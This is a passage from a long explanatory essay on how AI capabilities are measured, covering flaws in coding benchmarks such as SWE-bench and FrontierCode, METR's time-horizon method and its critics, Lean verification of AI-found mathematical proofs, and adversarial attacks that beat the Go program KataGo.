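OpenAI found the opposite error when it investigated why progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the remaining failures could have come from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of these problems (59.4%).

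In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. One issue was a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to take type hints into account. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior missing from the description. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

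This figure and METR's one issue in 27 measure different things. OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, where bad tests should be most common. METR's 31 failing patches were a small sample, not drawn at random. METR also asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and a working patch can fail that standard because of its style. OpenAI's 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

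If no model could legitimately pass the tests on those 82 problems, scores would not exceed about 84%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 95.0%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It therefore failed at most 25 problems and passed at least 57 of the 82.

Newer models may be better at guessing what a maintainer would call a function, but OpenAI found evidence for another explanation, contamination, which means that the training data contained the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of Django that had introduced it. Given a short hint about the login issue, GPT-5.2 also reproduced the human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini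 3 Flash reproduced details of other solutions in the same way.

Contamination can hide a bad test. A model that has memorized the function name the test expects passes where an equally good programmer would fail, and the score reveals neither the flaw in the test nor the contamination in the training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. The audit found false passes as well as false failures. Human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

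Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Publishers would have to disclose audit results, hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leaked solutions, and report a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

### Writing the maintainer's judgement down in advance

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow, and METR's 68% shows how far their verdicts can shift. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, has maintainers write down what they would look for in a review before any model attempts the task. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, much of it writing these criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

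Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails one. Others are weighted and cover matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Programs check whatever they can. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour. Another check runs the tests the model wrote on the old, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. A scope check limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can edit the reference tests before they run so that they match the names a patch uses, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. A language model also grades code quality against the maintainer's written instructions.

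The maintainers then test their own criteria. Each tries to write a wrong patch that passes and a valid but unusual patch that fails. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores distinguish them.

A C++ task shows what the maintainer's criteria add to unit tests. The task asks for a helper function that prints every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper only for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. The maintainer's criteria block the patch because, if somebody later changed where the helper sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new destination and the rest would still go to the error stream.

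Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps this method but draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. It gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place when the request mentions only the first. Cognition also rechecked the human solutions, and in 80% of the tasks its reference solution now differs from the one the project merged. Some of those changes fix overlooked edge cases, so the maintainers in METR's study may have had good reason to reject some of the merged human patches.

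At the launch of version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are averages. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on quality, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score.

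Cognition has a stake in the results. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's SWE-2 model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. But on version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions.

Models score far lower on FrontierCode than on the older benchmarks. The table compares four models from mid-2026 on SWE-Bench Pro and on FrontierCode Diamond, the 50 hardest of the first version's 150 tasks. The figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and from Lu and colleagues.

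| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

These four models rank in the same order on the older benchmark and the stricter one. Both the tasks and the grader changed between the benchmarks, so the drop of about 50 points can't be attributed to grading alone. METR's 24-point gap is smaller but easier to interpret, because it compares two judgments of the same patches.

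Criteria written in advance give repeatable results only if the grader applies them consistently. Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, tested this on another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, which uses a language model to decide whether a solution is "tasteful". Luu had the same grader mark the same patches ten more times, and its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. Switching to another grading model cut the number of solutions judged tasteful by more than half. The benchmark also fails patches that are at least twice as long as the reference, and one of the patches it failed seemed to differ from the reference only because it split one line of code into several.

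FrontierCode could have the same problem wherever a language model grades the code, and its blockers are also cut-offs. Cognition averages five runs of each model at every setting, but averaging cannot remove a grader's consistent preference for one style or catch a fault that the maintainer didn't think of when writing the criteria. Maintainers could use METR's procedure to measure how often the criteria miss such faults, by doing a blind review of a sample of the patches that passed every blocker.

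## How benchmark tasks differ from the work they stand for

Better graders cannot close the gap between benchmark tasks and the work they stand for. For AI agents, researchers have good figures on how much of that work benchmarks cover, but much less complete figures on how models perform on the work that benchmarks leave out.

### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, onto the US labour market. It arranges O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations, into two trees. One divides work by domain, from 23 job families such as Management down to single tasks such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other divides work by skill and ends in 41 activities such as "Getting Information".

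The researchers sampled 10,288 of the benchmark tasks and had GPT-5 assign each one to every branch it involved. Two people checked 90 of these assignments and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared each branch's share of benchmark tasks with its share of US employment.

Programming dominates the benchmarks, while computer and mathematical occupations employ only 7.6% of US workers. This comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch, because the total includes factory workers and others whose jobs no software agent could do. But largely digital fields are also underrepresented. A language model classed 88% of management work as digital, yet management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, while architecture and engineering are 71% digital and account for 0.7%.

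A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more kinds of work:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (varied office work) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

The 56.5% equals 13 of the 23 job families. Even this overstates the benchmarks' coverage, since a family counts as covered if it contains a single benchmark task.

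Benchmarks cover skills as unevenly as they cover domains. Their tasks are concentrated in "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how much they rely on each skill. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, which matters in most jobs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to benchmark designers favouring domains where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. This is plausible, but the study did not rate how easy tasks were to check, so it doesn't show how much of the skew this preference explains. Benchmark designers are mostly programmers, and they might have written mostly programming tasks anyway.

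The study's evidence is mixed on whether agents do worse at the work that benchmarks neglect. Agents did best at self-contained thinking and producing output. They did worse at coordinating with others, which benchmarks neglect, but also at finding information, which benchmarks favour.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's time-horizon suite allows a closer look at performance because METR recorded how long people took on the tasks and rated most of them for messiness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are decisions that take a person under 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight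 hours each.

Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks first. For most tasks the length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into 50%. The horizon h is the task length at which the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

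Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, this gives a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task length. On a four-hour task the odds are 59/240, or about one to four, so the model should succeed about 20% of the time.

The formula also shows why a long horizon may be of little use on work that is hard to check. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR points out that some hard-to-verify tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. By the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 98% only on tasks of about 72 seconds or less. That figure is a guess, because the suite has too few tasks to estimate such high success rates reliably.

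Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

To enter the suite, a task needs written instructions, any starting files and a program that scores the result. At least one person must have completed it from the instructions alone, which rules out jobs that depend on knowing a project's history or a company's priorities. Agents must be able to do it by typing commands, so few tasks involve looking at a screen. According to the January note, METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. That choice makes the suite harder for current models, while requiring a scoring program and clear instructions probably makes it easier than ordinary work, and nobody has measured the net effect.

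### Sixteen kinds of mess

Real work often involves vague goals, slow feedback and coordination with other people. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such complications, which they call messiness factors. These include whether the situation is novel, whether the agent can run out of a resource, and whether it must coordinate with others in real time. They marked each factor as present or absent in every task, except tasks that consist of one tiny decision, and counted the factors present in each.

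The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. By the same list, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If that trend held for producing a research paper, the success rate would be between 47 and 96 points lower than on a task of the same length and average messiness, depending on where the paper fell in its messiness range. Few models have success rates high enough to fall by 96 points, so the trend must stop being linear at some point. The suite has no task with a messiness score above 8, so its results can't show where, which is the missing-support problem again.

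On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points from January 2023 onwards in both the messier and the cleaner half. An evaluator who used only the clean tasks would have overestimated every model but got the rate of improvement about right.

That is encouraging, though the test was mild. A program could still score the tasks in the "messier half", and each of those tasks had at most half of the factors on the list. Equal progress on them is weak evidence about progress on work with 12 of the factors.

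### The fuzzy work that never enters the suite

Messiness scores describe only tasks already in the suite. Some evaluators who have experimented with collecting fuzzy tasks worry more about the tasks that METR and others leave out. Long projects contain more fuzzy work than short ones, so if a suite leaves out fuzzy tasks, its longest tasks would be the least like real work.

The error from using benchmark tasks to represent real work may grow with task length. A ten-minute benchmark task may be a fair stand-in for a ten-minute job, but few week-long projects come with a complete specification and a scoring program. As models' horizons grow from minutes to weeks, the tasks used to measure them become less typical of real work, so benchmarks could misstate how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are.

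The same evaluators suspect that models are especially good at tasks where they can check their own progress, partly because such tasks make good training material. Their evidence is informal, mostly an impression that models do worse when people grade the results.

One proposal is to collect fuzzy tasks from work engineers are already doing. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and a short note of what they intend to do. Afterwards, a language model expands the note into fuller instructions and drafts grading criteria, which the engineer checks. An agent then attempts the job from the saved copy. Either a language model grades the result against the criteria, or the engineer judges whether it could replace their own.

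The method takes little extra time because the engineer has just done the work. The proposers expect each judgement to take less than 5% of the time needed to make the task, so 20 judgements would take no longer than making the task.

Its weak point is the expanded instructions. The engineer checks them after learning what the goal turned out to be, so hindsight can remove the ambiguity that the task was supposed to test. The proposers also accept that strategy documents and exploratory research would remain too hard to grade. They suggest testing the skills involved as part of larger tasks, since an agent given a whole research question has to set priorities even when the question is clear.

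### The dispute over METR's human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark is too flawed for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from it. Witkin objects, among other things, that automatic scoring removes most value judgements, that no task involves other agents, and that few tasks punish a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues had listed these limits, but Witkin thinks they should have led with them, and points out that no model exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks. That figure must include longer tasks, since scores on messy tasks under an hour rose by 40 points. Witkin also found that 11 of the 35 task families that could be checked had public solutions, which models may have memorised.

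The more serious objection is that the human times may be too long, which would make every time horizon based on them too long as well. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional network, paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, and gave them unfamiliar code. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

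METR did not comment on the article, but it accepts part of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the task times probably overestimate what an expert would need, and that a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and says it is unknown whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

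The author still defends the trend. The suite's longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even large errors in the human times have a limited effect on the doubling time. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true ratio would be 1,000 and models would have gone through a quarter fewer doublings. Progress would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 283 days instead of 212.

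*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this defence by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, since an error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, so not every correction favours Witkin's argument. The analysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

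*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve makes almost any newly solved task extend the exponential trend, particularly when METR concentrates on models likely to set a record and developers are trying to improve on the same kind of task. Fithian's more flexible curve supports part of this argument, since it shows a range in which the horizon can grow tenfold with little gain in ability.

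Better human times wouldn't solve the training problem that the January note raises. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic grader decides which outputs to reward, and any task that METR can grade automatically could also be used for this training. To avoid overstating real-world ability entirely, METR would have to write more realistic gradable tasks than the developers do, which the note describes as hard.

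### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon measure to domains other than software. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes, similar to those for software, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

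When two domains improve at the same rate, the weaker one trails the stronger by a fixed length of time. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was 21 to 27 months behind software.

The comparison weakens the idea that rapid progress is limited to programming. It is much less useful for estimating progress on open-ended work, because nearly all of these domains have answer keys or programs that grade the results. A model can be two years behind at clicking buttons because its vision is poor, and that delay doesn't predict how far behind it is at judging research proposals.

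### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were barely hard enough to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

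Kinniment and colleagues' update of November 20 adds tasks that should take people far longer. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Besides failing to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. We would expect these results if the argument about fuzzy tasks is right. But they cover only a few kinds of task, and judging philosophy may be hard for models for reasons unrelated to how difficult it is to grade.

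*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam extrapolates from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. That would mean the extrapolation is wrong about the trend as well as the level, contrary to the messiness results from 2025. But Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's own measurements. Four months is also a short period for comparing growth rates, so the size of the gap deserves more weight than the difference in growth.

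### Faster progress at Anthropic

The difference between checkable tasks and other work also limited what METR could conclude about Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal performance data, employee surveys, information on computing power and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

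The public part of the evidence is mainly benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the 1.9-fold figure comes from AECI, an index of such scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

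An index built from checkable tasks can rise twice as fast as before even if progress on other work doesn't speed up. Suppose 20% of the target work is checkable, and that success on it used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If success on the remaining 80% still rises by 5 points a year, overall progress has gone from 6 points a year to 8, an increase of a third. If open-ended work has sped up just as much as checkable work, the overall pace has doubled, but the benchmark scores would be the same in both cases.

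METR did see other kinds of evidence, including data on model training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model, according to its list as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that its full case is stronger than the published one. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

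## Mathematics and games, where answers can be checked best

AI systems have made their most striking progress where results are easiest to check. In 2026 they solved famous open problems in mathematics and came close to a perfect score on a game benchmark that every earlier model had failed. Graders in both fields make few mistakes, so the grading gap is small, but it is less clear what a pass shows.

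### Three ways to mark mathematics

The easiest way to mark mathematics is to compare a final answer with a key. FrontierMath does this with unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains. The reasoning has no effect on the score, so a model that guesses a pattern from small cases gets the same point as one that proves it.

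A proof has no short answer to compare with a reference, so experts have to read it. They pass it if they can follow the argument and find no error. This takes hours, and they sometimes miss errors.

In a *formal proof*, the statement and every step are written in a programming language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from results it has already checked.

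| Grader | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer matches the key | Whether the reasoning holds and the key is right |
| Expert-marked proof | Experts found no error | Errors the experts missed |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the intended one, and why it is true |

### Right answers and wrong proofs

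In early 2025, models looked much better at mathematics when graded by final answers than when graded by proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with expert judges marking the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. The other models scored below 5%, although several did well in contests that ask only for a number. The models often assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and some boxed a "final answer" when the problem didn't ask for one, probably a habit from training on final answers. When two models marked the proofs, their scores were up to 20 times too high.

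This weakness had shrunk four months later, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with complete written proofs.

Grading proofs remained difficult. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the solutions step by step, rejecting any step that contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough support. They accepted 58% of the 1,860 steps, but a single bad step invalidates a proof. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, yet only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right.

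The researchers then asked 29 models to grade the same solutions. The weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. Judging from the published averages, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was the best grader. On whole solutions, it was right about 94% of the time for either the correct or the incorrect proofs and about 86% of the time for the other group, but the two groups can't be told apart from the averages.

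### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record score of 13%, by GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's later *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. As with the coding benchmarks, the errors had made good models look worse than they were.

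OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro's results don't support this suspicion, since it solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld.

### What the checkers of the Riemann proof certified

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues called it the "grand example" of a problem whose solutions are hard to verify. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers verified it in about a day.

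They could do this because people had done much of the work in advance. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
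- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

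The conditions about the statement matter because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and the theorem is about positive ones, so no proof of it could pass. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof can then pass without proving the intended theorem.

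In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems. According to Xena, 290 results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

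Formal proof saves people from checking the argument, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, which can be hard. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib.

### Which open problems AI can solve

A list of solved problems includes only successes. Readers seldom learn how many problems a company's models attempted, so the list shows what is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

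Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how many problems the models attempted as well as how many they solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Only a formal proof or disproof counted. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

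With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. It solved some of them reliably, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts. It made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems without solving any of them. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Requiring a formal proof probably makes the score too low, since a model may find a proof but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The ratio of formal to written length is called the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). At 45 lines to a page, it is about 1,500 for this proof, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could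 cite.

Selection also affects which problems get onto such tests. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, the organization's head of benchmarking, describes the search for problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable as working under "somewhat unnatural constraints".

The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against the idea that AI solves only famous problems that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody, therefore, picked it afterwards from a list of successes. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem was beyond current AI and that humans and AI together might make further progress around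 2050.

One success on a problem chosen in advance doesn't establish a success rate, and Astra's 3% is weak evidence of what a company can achieve with a newer model and a far larger budget. Still, the two results together show that AI can solve some hard problems but not every problem it is given.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On September 11, 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

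The complaint is about construct validity. For centuries, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new understanding, because people could rarely find one without it. Other mathematicians then simplified the ideas over many years until students could learn them from textbooks. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone gaining that understanding, so a solution is now weaker evidence of the understanding mathematicians wanted.

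The Riemann proof fits this description. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that its written explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some mathematicians do not share the medalists' worry. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medalist, explained on his blog why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics but predicts that the objections "will not age well". He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb.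 A community may likewise need years to interpret an AI's proof.

Some AI results are already easier to learn from than others. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ordered three new results by how "digested" they were. The first was a result on the Euler equations of fluid flow, which has both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. Lean checks whether a proof is correct but doesn't measure how much readers learn from it, so evaluators who care about that need another test.

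### What carries over to work without a theorem

The 2026 results show that AI systems can carry out very long chains of correct reasoning, which many kinds of open-ended work also require. Sceptics can no longer attribute poor performance on such work to an inability to reason.

A reliable checker also helps the system being tested. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Lean identifies the valid proof, and the failed attempts use only computing time.

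Now suppose nobody can check the results formally, and a model grades them as accurately as GPT-5 did in *Hard2Verify*. On average, five of the 500 attempts are correct. If the grader accepts 94% of correct proofs and rejects 86% of wrong ones, it passes about 5 correct proofs and 69 wrong ones. If it instead accepts 86% of correct proofs and rejects 94% of wrong ones, it passes about 4 correct proofs and 30 wrong ones. In both cases, most of the proofs that pass are wrong, even though the model that wrote them is as able as before.

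A manager who asks whether a research proposal deserves two years of work is even worse off, because extra attempts would produce more opinions and there would be no program to pick out the right one. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", a large category in which he includes making AI better at making AI.

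Skill doesn't carry over evenly even between checkable fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a mathematics index but scored 164 on a separate software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. No mathematics score can show whether training on mathematics improves a model's conversation or judgement.

### What a win rate measures

Games have an even clearer standard than mathematics, since the rules determine who won. But a win rate is an average over the opponents a player faced. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against most opponents but only 3% against one unusual kind. Its overall win rate is 98% if it faces that kind in 1% of its games, but 51% if it faces that kind in half of them.

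KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

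Human amateurs could easily beat the adversarial program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

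*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, which its developers had already done; repeated rounds of training against new attackers; and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on that attack.

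KataGo's earlier win rates were accurate for the opponents it had met, but they could not show how it would do against a style of play that had hardly ever come up in self-play. Reweighting its old games could not have fixed this. A formal proof is safer in this respect because it covers every case of the theorem. A skilled player may still lose to an unfamiliar strategy, and an AI system that behaves well in the situations testers thought of may still behave badly in others.

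### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

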